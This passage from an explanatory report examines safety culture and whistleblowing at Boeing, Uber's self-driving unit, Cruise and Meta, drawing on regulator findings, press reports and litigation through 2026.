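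Production continued to increase, and Pierson retired early in August. The Seattle Times reported that by the first week of September the factory was about 31,000 jobs behind schedule, with each job being one task, such as running a test or installing a part. Some work groups also asked for a pause, but managers told them this was impossible because of the effect on suppliers, airlines and the share price.

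After the Lion Air crash, Pierson wrote to Muilenburg, to Boeing's lawyers and, in February 2019, to every member of the board. A company lawyer spoke to him, but he said no director replied. He then wrote to the FAA, which interviewed him only after members of Congress pressed it to. Muilenburg testified that Boeing had reviewed Pierson's concerns and added quality checks, but acknowledged it had not changed the production rate. Boeing slowed the line in April 2019, after the second crash, and stopped it in January 2020. By then it had about 400 undelivered aircraft in storage, and its stated reasons for the halt were about deliveries and the uncertain date of the MAX's return to service.

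The House Committee found no evidence that the production problems Pierson described contributed to either crash, and Pierson said he knew of no specific defect that had. His case shows how Boeing responded to a well-informed warning, and the quality of that response doesn't depend on whether an accident followed. Campbell had 38 unfinished aircraft and a tired workforce, which were good reasons to slow down, but his superiors were telling investors that output would keep rising.

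### John Barnett's retaliation claim

John Barnett was a quality manager at Boeing's factory in North Charleston, South Carolina, which builds the 787 Dreamliner. He said that workers had fitted parts taken from scrap, that sharp metal shavings were collecting near wiring, and that emergency oxygen systems had failed tests. In 2017, the year he retired, he complained to OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, which also handles retaliation claims in aviation. He alleged that managers had lowered his performance ratings and blocked his transfers because he insisted on recording defects.

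The FAA confirmed part of his account of the factory. Its inspectors found that Boeing had lost track of dozens of defective parts, and the agency ordered the company to correct this. It also required Boeing to clear metal shavings from new 787s before delivery. Boeing maintained that the shavings did not endanger flights. It acknowledged that a supplier had sent some faulty oxygen bottles but said it had removed them before they reached any aircraft.

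OSHA rejected Barnett's retaliation claim, and he appealed to an administrative law judge. In March 2024, before the judge could hear the case, he died of a gunshot wound in Charleston, where he was giving evidence for the appeal. The police concluded that he had killed himself. His family sued Boeing over his death, and the company settled in 2025. The FAA's findings make Barnett's account of the defects more credible, but they cannot show why his managers treated him as they did.

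### Sam Salehpour's claims about the 787

Workers build the Boeing 787's body by joining large composite sections, and they are supposed to fill any small gaps at the joints with thin pieces called shims. In April 2024, Sam Salehpour, a Boeing quality engineer, publicly alleged that workers forced sections together, which hid gaps during measurement, and left some gaps unfilled. He argued that the extra stress could wear out the joints early over thousands of flights. He also said that managers told him to keep quiet and moved him to another aircraft programme. He took his concerns to the FAA and testified before a Senate subcommittee.

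Nobody disputes that the 787 had such gaps. Boeing had found some that exceeded its own limits, and it stopped most deliveries for more than a year from 2021 while working out repairs under FAA supervision. People disagree about whether the repairs and new methods solved the problem, and whether the remaining gaps matter. Boeing called Salehpour's claims inaccurate. It said it had put a test airframe through many more simulated flights than an aircraft makes in its life, and that neither this test nor inspections of older 787s had found fatigue damage. It also said it prohibits retaliation.

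The fatigue test is Boeing's stronger argument if the joints on the test airframe had gaps like those Salehpour described. Inspections of aircraft in service are weaker evidence because this kind of damage may take decades to appear. The FAA opened an investigation in 2024 and left the 787 in service. The evidence of danger is therefore weaker for Salehpour's complaint than for Barnett's, although Boeing's own repairs had confirmed that the joints could be defective.

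### Why employees distrusted the reporting channels

After the MAX crashes, Congress ordered a review of safety at Boeing, and the FAA convened a panel of experts in March 2023. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys, and held over 250 interviews at six sites. Its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, came out in February 2024 with 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

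The panel observed a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Interviewees, including employees who do certification work for the FAA, questioned whether Boeing's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. Boeing had surveyed the certification employees in 2016 and had since reorganised their management, which the panel thought left less room for interference. But a manager could still punish these employees through their salary or their ranking for furlough (unpaid leave when work is short).

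Besides fear, Boeing employees faced complex safety procedures that kept changing. ABC17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation* quotes the panel as saying that confusion about the various programmes "may discourage employees from submitting safety concerns". Isidore and Wallace (2024), in *FAA finds aircraft maker's culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation*, reported that the panel also found no "objective evidence of a foundational commitment to safety" to match Boeing's descriptions of itself.

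Boeing responded that it had taken important steps to encourage employees to speak up and had more work to do. In a September 2024 statement titled *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, the FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone.

### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, shortly before the panel reported, a door plug flew off the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at about 16,000 feet. The plug fills an opening that some airlines use as an exit. The aircraft was carrying 177 people, eight of whom suffered minor injuries, according to CBS News.

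In June 2025, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reported that workers at the Renton factory had opened the plug and closed it again without replacing the four bolts meant to hold it. According to Michigan Public (2025), any one of the bolts could have prevented the accident, and investigators never found them or learned who had reinstalled the plug.

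Boeing's procedures allowed only certain technicians to open or close these door plugs, and none of them was working when colleagues closed this one. The inspection depended on a record that the people doing the work had to create. The NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* explains that nobody had properly documented the work, so no inspection followed.

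The board found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. *NTSB Chair says systemic failures led to door plug flying off Boeing* (Funk, 2025) reports that the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, also blamed the FAA and said the accident would never have happened if Boeing and the FAA had both done enough. FLYING's *NTSB Releases Final Report on Alaska Door Plug Failure* reports that the board recommended a redesigned plug for existing and new aircraft, better training, and better tracking of removed parts.

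Boeing had heard about this kind of failure from one of its own managers long before the plug came off in flight. In 2018, Pierson warned in an email that employees at the same factory were bypassing established processes. His email came too early to count as a warning about this particular aircraft, and pausing production in 2018 might not have changed how the factory documented its work in 2023.

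### Output, bonuses and the number of reports

In January 2024, after the door-plug accident, the FAA barred Boeing from raising production of the MAX, and it did not allow an increase until October 2025. The limit was milder than the halt Pierson had wanted, but it removed the immediate reward for rushing, because Boeing could not use the time it saved to build extra aircraft. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Systemic failures led to a door plug flying off a Boeing 737* (2025) reported that by June 2025 the NTSB considered that Boeing and the FAA had both improved their training and processes but still needed to get better at identifying manufacturing risks.

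In 2024 Boeing also changed the annual bonuses in its commercial aircraft division, giving safety and quality more weight than financial results. This is a clear improvement on rewarding a chief engineer for meeting the schedule. It also gives safety much more weight than BP's bonus formula at Texas City, which put costs far ahead of safety. The effect depends on how Boeing measures safety and quality, however. If a manager's bonus falls whenever employees report a defect, the manager gains by discouraging reports. A bonus for fixing reported defects quickly would avoid that problem.

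In early 2024 Boeing reported a several-fold rise in submissions to Speak Up, its internal reporting channel, compared with a year before. On its own, this rise could be good or bad news, because the number of reports is the number of defects multiplied by the share that employees report. Suppose a factory has 1,000 defects and employees report 10% of them, or 100. If better quality control cuts defects to 600 and greater trust raises the share reported to 30%, reports rise to 180. They would also rise to 180 if trust stayed the same and defects increased to 1,800.

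The timing suggests that the rise at Boeing came mostly from greater willingness to report. Defects are unlikely to have multiplied within weeks of the door-plug accident, when Boeing's leaders were publicly urging employees to speak up. But some employees may have reported because they were alarmed or expected the FAA to be watching, while still doubting that their managers would protect them.

To tell whether a rise in reports reflects more defects or greater trust among employees, Boeing would need a count of defects that doesn't depend on employees' willingness to report them, such as defects found in random inspections or by airlines after delivery. If that count fell while reports rose, greater trust would probably explain the rise. Boeing could also repeat the question it asked in 2016, when 29% of the representatives who responded feared what would happen if they reported being pressured.

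## Uber: a self-driving test programme without a safety division

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber, the ride-hailing company, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division. BP and Boeing both had safety staff, though managers could overrule or ignore them.

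The fullest account of the crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which draws on the car's sensor data and video. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television programme on her phone. The investigators had to explain both why the software did not brake for someone it had detected and why the employee wasn't watching.

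### What the car detected

The car was driving itself at 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classed objects as vehicles, bicycles, pedestrians or "other", and predicted each object's path from its class and earlier positions. For instance, it predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It treated anything classed as "other" as stationary. Whenever it changed an object's class, it discarded the object's earlier positions.

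| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

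Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it erased the record of her movement, although she was crossing the road the whole time. It never classed her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this, since it trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers. The operators told investigators that they saw jaywalkers routinely.

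### Why the car did not brake

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any hard braking, during which the software would check the hazard or the operator would take over. The operator got no alert when the pause began. Uber added the pause because of false alarms, which could make the car brake violently for things that weren't there, and that is also dangerous. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. By then hard braking couldn't prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

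Uber had also limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road. When the emergency began, the car was moving at 43 mph and was about 73 feet from Herzberg. A car's stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration, which comes to about 87 feet at Uber's limit and 68 feet at the car's full capacity. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so full braking might not have stopped the car in time, but it would have made the impact far slower.

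The car, a Volvo XC90, came with an emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had a commercial interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also tested the standard car on a closed course and found that it either avoided a dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

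Uber had a technical reason for each of these engineering choices, and the NTSB accepted that a brief pause could be reasonable in a system still under development. But together the choices left the operator as the main protection. Within nine months of the crash, Uber had resolved the conflict with Volvo's braking by moving its radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system would take priority. It could have delayed its road tests until it had done this work, so its decision to go ahead without Volvo's braking was partly about time.

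### One operator instead of two

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other logged the car's behaviour on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person. Uber told investigators that this let it run more test cars. The same staff could cover up to twice as many hours of driving. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people.

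A second person could have spotted hazards and would also have reminded the first to pay attention. Uber might have made up for the loss by monitoring its operators, since a camera filmed them throughout each trip. Tempe had 16 supervisors for 254 operators, but the supervisors rarely watched the video, usually only after someone had reported a possible infraction. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. Its policy prescribed dismissal, but it dismissed only nine and retrained the rest. Catching 18 with so few checks suggests that many more were breaking the ban.

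The operator in Tempe, Rafaela Vasquez, looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. On an earlier lap of the same road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. The investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had ever reviewed her video. She had driven the route 73 times in self-driving mode and had no reprimands. In late 2017, Uber had rewarded her for professionalism, collaboration and initiative, qualities that, like BP's injury rates, had little to do with the main hazard.

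Her lapse was serious but foreseeable. People are poor at monitoring a machine that seldom fails, and they grow less attentive as it improves, which researchers call automation complacency. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. There is a strong case that the resource choices contributed to Herzberg's death, because a second person or regular video checks would have addressed the operator's inattention.

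Nobody at the unit assessed such risks full-time. The head of operations, who had no experience of safety management, was also the safety manager, so the person who ran the tests was responsible for judging whether they were safe. The unit had no formal safety plan, and no regulator required one. Arizona required no application from companies that tested with a person in the car, and the federal road safety agency only invited developers to submit a safety assessment, which it did not evaluate.

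### Robbie Miller's email

On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the unit's testing operations, sent its leaders an 890-word email. The Information, which first reported the email, listed the recipients as unit head Eric Meyhofer, software vice-president Jon Thomason and five other executives and lawyers. Miller warned that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of poor behaviour by the operator or the technology.

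In other parts of the email, quoted by Gizmodo, Miller wrote that a car was damaged "nearly every other day in February", that some drivers did not seem properly vetted or trained, and that drivers were rarely fired for repeated infractions. One car had driven several metres along a pavement, and the incident was "essentially ignored" until he raised it. Miller, who had worked on Google's self-driving project, now called Waymo, wrote that he would not have been surprised if Waymo had grounded its whole fleet for weeks over the same behaviour.

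He asked Uber to put a second person back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018). MyJoyOnline reported that he also wanted Uber to cut the fleet by up to 85%, stop testing after every accident and review incidents immediately instead of leaving logs unread for days or weeks. Packt's *Uber manager warned the leadership team of the inadequacy of safety procedures* (2018) noted that he believed the smaller fleet would not slow development. If he was right, most of the cars added risk without speeding up development, and Uber gained little by spreading its operators across more of them.

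Uber's records list 37 crashes and other incidents between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, or about two a month. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. Miller's figure implies a higher rate, with roughly 14 cases of damage in February alone. Both counts could be right, because Uber's list covers only cars that were driving themselves, while Miller may have included scrapes under manual control. The Information also found support for his account when it checked his claims with 15 former and five current employees. His complaint about discipline fits the NTSB's finding that half of the operators caught using phones kept their jobs.

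The executives reportedly did not reply. Miller's superior told him that the team would look into the matter, and Miller soon left for another job. One source told The Information that his points went into the company's review after the crash. Five days was too short to retrain hundreds of operators, and a slow reply does not prove that the executives had rejected his advice. But Uber could have restored the second operator within a day by running fewer cars, since it halted its tests that quickly on 19 March.

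### Who answered for the crash

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risk poorly, supervising its operators weakly and neglecting automation complacency, and it attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. The other factors it cited were Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

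Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county, whose attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The law firm Jones Day (2019) pointed out that she gave no further reasons. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

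Vasquez had broken a rule she knew, and prosecuting her was reasonable. But she had no power to put a second person in the car or make supervisors watch the video. Her conviction may make other operators more careful. It gives a firm almost no financial reason to pay for a second operator, because the penalty falls on the employee and does not increase the losses the firm expects to bear.

Civil claims can increase that share. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* recounts that Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. If the family had gone to trial, federal law would have barred them from using the NTSB's report as evidence, so they would have had to prove the company's failings by other means.

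Uber also lost time. It stopped testing self-driving cars on public roads for nine months, Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test, and it closed the Tempe operation in May 2018. Gizmodo reported that Uber had planned a commercial robotaxi service in Arizona and cancelled it after the crash. For a company trying to launch such a service quickly, these losses probably mattered more than any likely fine. They are a reason to spend on safety, though mainly to prevent accidents as public as this one, since Uber had lost no permits over the damage that Miller described in February.

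### What Uber changed

Uber resumed road tests in December 2018 with two people in each car. A new camera system tracked the driver's gaze, sounded a chime after several seconds of inattention and sent a report to a supervisor. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Uber removed the one-second pause, let its software brake hard even when that could only make a collision less severe, and stopped it from discarding an object's earlier positions. The software could also predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new version identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber ran the simulation itself, and its engineers already knew the details of the crash, so the result is better evidence that they had fixed these faults than that the car was safe in general.

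The unit also created a safety department under an experienced manager and moved operator training and operational safety into it, away from the teams that developed and tested the cars. Any employee could now report a concern and request a halt to testing. This would have given Miller a formal channel, but not the power to order a halt.

Many of these measures cost little compared with the delay to testing. Before the crash, Uber had tested in five places, at up to 45 mph in Tempe. In November 2019 it was still limiting its road tests to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. The NTSB judged that the changes began to address the problems, and Uber expected to finish its new safety management system by 2024. But in 2020 it announced that it would sell the unit to Aurora, a self-driving start-up, as BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023)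 noted.

### Cruise and incomplete disclosure

Cruise had kept two people in its test cars when Uber switched to one, but by 2023 it was running cars with nobody inside. That October in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and dragged her as it tried to pull over. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise's early reports to federal regulators left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, and federal authorities later fined the company over the incomplete reports.

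Unlike Uber, Cruise paid penalties as a company, but largely for what it had failed to disclose. Such penalties give a firm a reason to report accidents honestly, but they encourage spending on prevention only indirectly, by making regulators more likely to learn of a hazard and act on it. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. The accident and the lost permits had set Cruise back, but it is unclear how much they contributed to that decision.

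## Meta: revenue limits on safety teams

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, makes nearly all its money from advertising. Some of the ads are scams, and Meta loses revenue when it removes them. Because it records what each advertiser pays, it can estimate the cost of a safety measure more precisely than an oil refiner or aircraft maker can. In 2025 it used such an estimate to limit how much revenue one of its safety teams could cost it.

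### The cap on lost revenue

Reuters revealed the limit in November 2025, using internal documents. The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the articles. In late 2024 Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16bn. Staff estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning those with clear signs of fraud. Those ads alone earned Meta about $7bn a year.

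According to a document from February 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions costing Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue in the first half of the year. Revenue for those six months was about $90bn:

0.15% × $90bn = 0.0015 × $90bn = $135m

This allowance also had to cover legitimate ads that the team blocked by mistake. With no mistakes, the team could block scam ads worth $135m, about 4% of the $3.5bn that the higher-risk scam ads earned in six months. If half of the blocked revenue came from legitimate ads, the team could remove only about 2%.

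A cap like this implicitly sets how much a measure must save users for each dollar of revenue Meta gives up. Suppose the team can choose from three measures. The first would cost Meta $50m in revenue and save users $500m, the second would cost $85m and save $340m, and the third would cost $100m and save $200m. The first two use up the $135m limit, so the team has to give up the third, although it would save users two dollars for every dollar Meta lost. If scams doubled, the cap would stay the same, and the team would have to pass up even better measures.

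Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a newer figure.

Meta's targets offer some support for his first point. Executives planned to reduce the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods to 7.3% by the end of 2025, a drop of 2.8 percentage points, or almost 19 times the cap. But revenue growth alone could produce much of that drop. If total revenue rose by 20% and revenue from banned ads stayed flat, the share would fall to 8.4% without Meta giving up any revenue. The manager in charge also wrote to the team, "We have specific revenue guardrails." He may have been willing to make exceptions, but he was clearly telling his staff to treat the cap as a constraint.

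### Expected fines and actual lawsuits

Meta expected regulators to fine it up to $1bn over scam ads. A document from November 2024 concluded that a settlement would almost certainly cost less than the $3.5bn Meta earned every six months from the scam ads carrying the most legal risk. Less than two months of that revenue would pay a $1bn fine. According to the same document, Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulators were about to act, rather than voluntarily vet advertisers more closely. Stone denied that this was company policy and said Meta fought fraud because users and legitimate advertisers didn't want it.

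The $1bn forecast may be too low. In April 2026 the Consumer Federation of America sued Meta, relying partly on the reported cap, according to *Lawsuit Accuses Meta of Profiting From Widespread Fraud On Its Platforms* (Lennett, 2026). IBTimes UK's *Mark Cuban Says Facebook Knew* reported that Rhode Island's attorney general sued over scam ads that October, and that Poland asked the European Commission to fine Meta €250m.

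MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026) reports that the federation and Meta disagree over whether Section 230 covers the case. That federal law protects platforms from liability for what users post. Meta also argues that its terms of service never promised the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026).

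Meta says it removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone complained. These figures don't measure how many scam ads got through. Meta also says user complaints about scam ads fell by more than half in 18 months, which is more relevant, but people may stop complaining if they expect Meta to ignore them.

### When Meta banned an advertiser

Meta's software estimated how likely each advertiser was to be committing fraud, and Meta banned those it rated at least 95% likely. Let p be the probability of fraud, H the harm from leaving a fraudster in place and L the harm from banning an honest advertiser. A ban does more good than harm if p × H is greater than (1 − p) × L. At p = 0.95 the two sides are equal when L is 19 times H, so if a ban were the only option, the threshold would be right only if one mistaken ban did as much harm as leaving 19 fraudsters in place. That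 is hard to defend when an honest business can appeal and a victim may never recover their savings.

But Meta also had a milder sanction it called a penalty bid. Advertisers compete for space in an auction, and Meta made suspected fraudsters pay more to win. They won fewer auctions but paid more for those they won, which offset part of Meta's lost revenue. Stone said scam reports fell in tests and revenue fell slightly. The policy therefore probably reduced fraud, but an advertiser that Meta thought 94% likely to be a fraudster could keep buying ads.

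Meta also allowed big spenders more strikes. It blocked a small advertiser for financial fraud only after at least eight strikes, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 without being blocked.

### Staff, computing power and the China team

The documents also describe cuts to staff and compute. According to a plan for the first half of 2023, Meta had laid off everyone on the team that handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands. It had also told safety staff to restrict their use of computing power and merely "keep the lights on" because it was putting so much into virtual reality and AI. That year, safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96%. The goal was to reduce this to 75%, or about 75,000 reports a week. Stone acknowledged the layoffs but said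 Meta had since greatly expanded the staff working on scam ads.

The clearest evidence that withdrawing a safety team did harm comes from Meta's business in China. Chinese companies cannot advertise on Facebook to people in China, but they can to people abroad, and they paid Meta more than $18bn in 2024. Meta calculated that 19% of this revenue came from scams and other banned ads. It set up a dedicated team, and the share fell to 9% in the second half of 2024.

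Meta then asked the team to pause. A document attributed the request to an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", meaning chief executive Mark Zuckerberg. Meta disbanded the team, lifted a freeze on new Chinese ad agencies and shelved other measures that had worked in tests. By mid-2025, banned ads' share was back up to about 16%. At 2024 sales, that seven-point rise was worth about $1.3bn a year.

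Reuters could not establish exactly what Zuckerberg had decided. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure and had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. Meta froze new agencies again in late 2024 after half of the revenue from newly verified ones turned out to come from violations of its rules.

Meta changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the rebound came from disbanding the team. Fraudsters may also have learned to avoid the team's methods. But the share halved during the effort and rose again after it stopped, which is strong evidence that the measures as a whole had worked. Meta had this evidence within months, whereas a refinery can operate for decades before an accident shows whether its safety measures are adequate.

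Revenue also affected individual decisions. In May 2025 staff found that 800 Chinese accounts had run $28m of rule-breaking ads in a month. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible, and a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts that ran $2.8m of these ads a month, a tenth of the total, and first checked that the ad growth staff would not object. Stone said that these numbers weren't final and that Meta removed dozens of accounts.

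### Frances Haugen and the ranking of posts

Meta had faced similar accusations four years earlier, when it was still called Facebook. Frances Haugen, a former product manager there, gave thousands of pages of internal documents to The Wall Street Journal, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors.

Some of the documents concerned a 2018 change to how Facebook ranked posts. People were commenting and posting less, and Facebook wanted to reverse this by promoting "meaningful social interactions". According to the Journal, a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment 30. A pleasant post with 100 likes would score 100, while one that provoked ten long, angry comments would score 300. Facebook's researchers found that the new ranking favoured divisive posts and that false and violent material was especially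 common among reshared posts.

The researchers proposed several remedies. One was to remove the boost that the software gave to posts it predicted would spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook did this for posts about politics and health. But in 2020, according to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the change to other subjects if it would noticeably reduce the interactions the company was trying to increase.

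Staff also argued for years that Facebook should give less weight to the angry emoji, and it cut the weight to zero in September 2020. The Washington Post reported that people then saw less misinformation and disturbing content and were just as active as before. A company may therefore put off safety measures because it wrongly assumes they will drive users away.

In December 2020, a month after the US presidential election, Facebook dissolved its civic integrity team, which worked on election misinformation and similar political harms. Haugen had been a member, and she said that dissolving the team contributed to the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. Facebook said it had moved the team's work into a larger group so that other areas could benefit. The documents are good evidence of which fixes Facebook adopted or refused, but they cannot show that keeping the team intact would have prevented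 the attack.

Zuckerberg wrote in 2021 that it was "just not true" that the company put profit before safety. He pointed out that the 2018 changes also reduced the number of viral videos shown, which Facebook expected to reduce the time people spent on the site. His point is fair for time spent, but the documents concern comments and reshares, which Facebook did want to increase.

### Attaullah Baig and security at WhatsApp

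Attaullah Baig, WhatsApp's former head of security, sued Meta in September 2025. He alleged that WhatsApp had too few security staff, that about 1,500 engineers had access to user data without proper controls, and that attackers took over about 100,000 accounts a day. Meta allegedly blocked features his team had built to reduce the harm. Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* reported that he filed a complaint with the SEC in November 2024 and told Zuckerberg about it the following month. Meta dismissed him in February 2025.

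Baig also accused colleagues of manipulating measures of harm to improve their performance ratings. According to the blog Frank on Fraud (2025), he claimed that one engineer could not work on security because ratings drove everything at Meta. Another engineer allegedly said that Meta "doesn't do anything for security unless forced by the FTC" (the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer and privacy law). This resembles the strategy Reuters found in the documents on scam ads, but these are Baig's accounts of private conversations.

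Carl Woog, a WhatsApp spokesman, said Meta had dismissed Baig for poor performance and that he was now making "distorted claims". Baig lost his job within months of going to the SEC, which fits his version but doesn't rule out poor performance.

The court has so far considered only whether Baig's allegations, if true, would show that Meta broke the law. He sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees who report fraud against investors or breaches of SEC rules. Weak security is not necessarily fraud or a breach of those rules. In March 2026 a judge dismissed the case but let him try again. The judge found that Baig had not adequately alleged that he reported breaches of SEC rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026). Kim's *Meta Ends WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit For Now* (2026) reports that the judge also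 found that his reports did not relate to internal accounting controls.

In September the judge let part of the case go ahead on a rewritten complaint (Berg, 2026, *Meta Trims But Can't End Cybersecurity Pro's Retaliation Suit*). Meta then argued that Baig had not shown that the managers responsible for the alleged retaliation knew of his protected reports (Law360, *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*). On 27 November the judge ruled that Meta and three executives must face the claim because Baig had plausibly alleged that they knew or suspected he had made such reports (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Must Face Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit*). Baig still has to prove this, and a win would establish retaliation, not the accuracy of everything he said about WhatsApp's security.

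### Research on children in virtual reality

Also in September 2025, The Washington Post reported that current and former Meta employees had given Congress documents about children's safety in virtual reality. The employees alleged that, after Haugen's disclosures, Meta's lawyers began to screen, edit and sometimes block sensitive research. Two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. He alleged that Meta then ordered the recording and notes deleted.

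Meta said the employees had picked documents to create a false narrative. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual-reality division since 2022, including some on young people's safety. It added that privacy law requires companies to delete data from children under 13 if it was collected without a parent's consent.

The 180 studies are evidence that Meta had no general ban on such research, but they are not evidence against the claim that lawyers removed the most damaging parts. The privacy rule could explain a deletion, but Meta could have recorded the hazard without identifying the child. The hearing did not settle the dispute because senators cannot rule on who is right.

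The revenue cap restricted what staff could do about known scams. If the researchers are right, Meta also limited safety work by blocking research, which would keep the company from learning about a hazard.

### From human to automated risk review

Meta, like Google and Microsoft, reviews new products for possible harm before release. Its human reviewers used to decide whether a change to its apps could go ahead. In May 2025, NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these risk assessments. The product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision listing the risks and requirements. The team would then confirm for itself that it had met the requirements.

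Automation would speed up reviews, since teams would no longer wait for a human reviewer, and specialists could concentrate on difficult cases. If 90% of assessments were automated, human reviewers would handle 100 of every 1,000. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for new or complex issues. But according to documents NPR obtained, it was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, and Michel Protti, a Meta executive, told staff that automated reviews were more consistent.

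A former executive told NPR that faster launches with less scrutiny would create more risk. Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, said automation could streamline reviews but warned that their quality would suffer if Meta took it too far. He said most product managers and engineers were not privacy experts, and that past self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises.

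The critics' argument is strongest for products with unfamiliar risks, because the software relies on a team's questionnaire answers, and a team won't report a hazard it hasn't noticed. Boeing's door-plug inspection failed similarly because it relied on a record that workers hadn't made. For routine changes, though, software may apply the rules more consistently than a hurried reviewer. Meta could test this by having people recheck a random sample of the automated approvals and count the serious risks they find.

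### Testimony and verdicts in 2026

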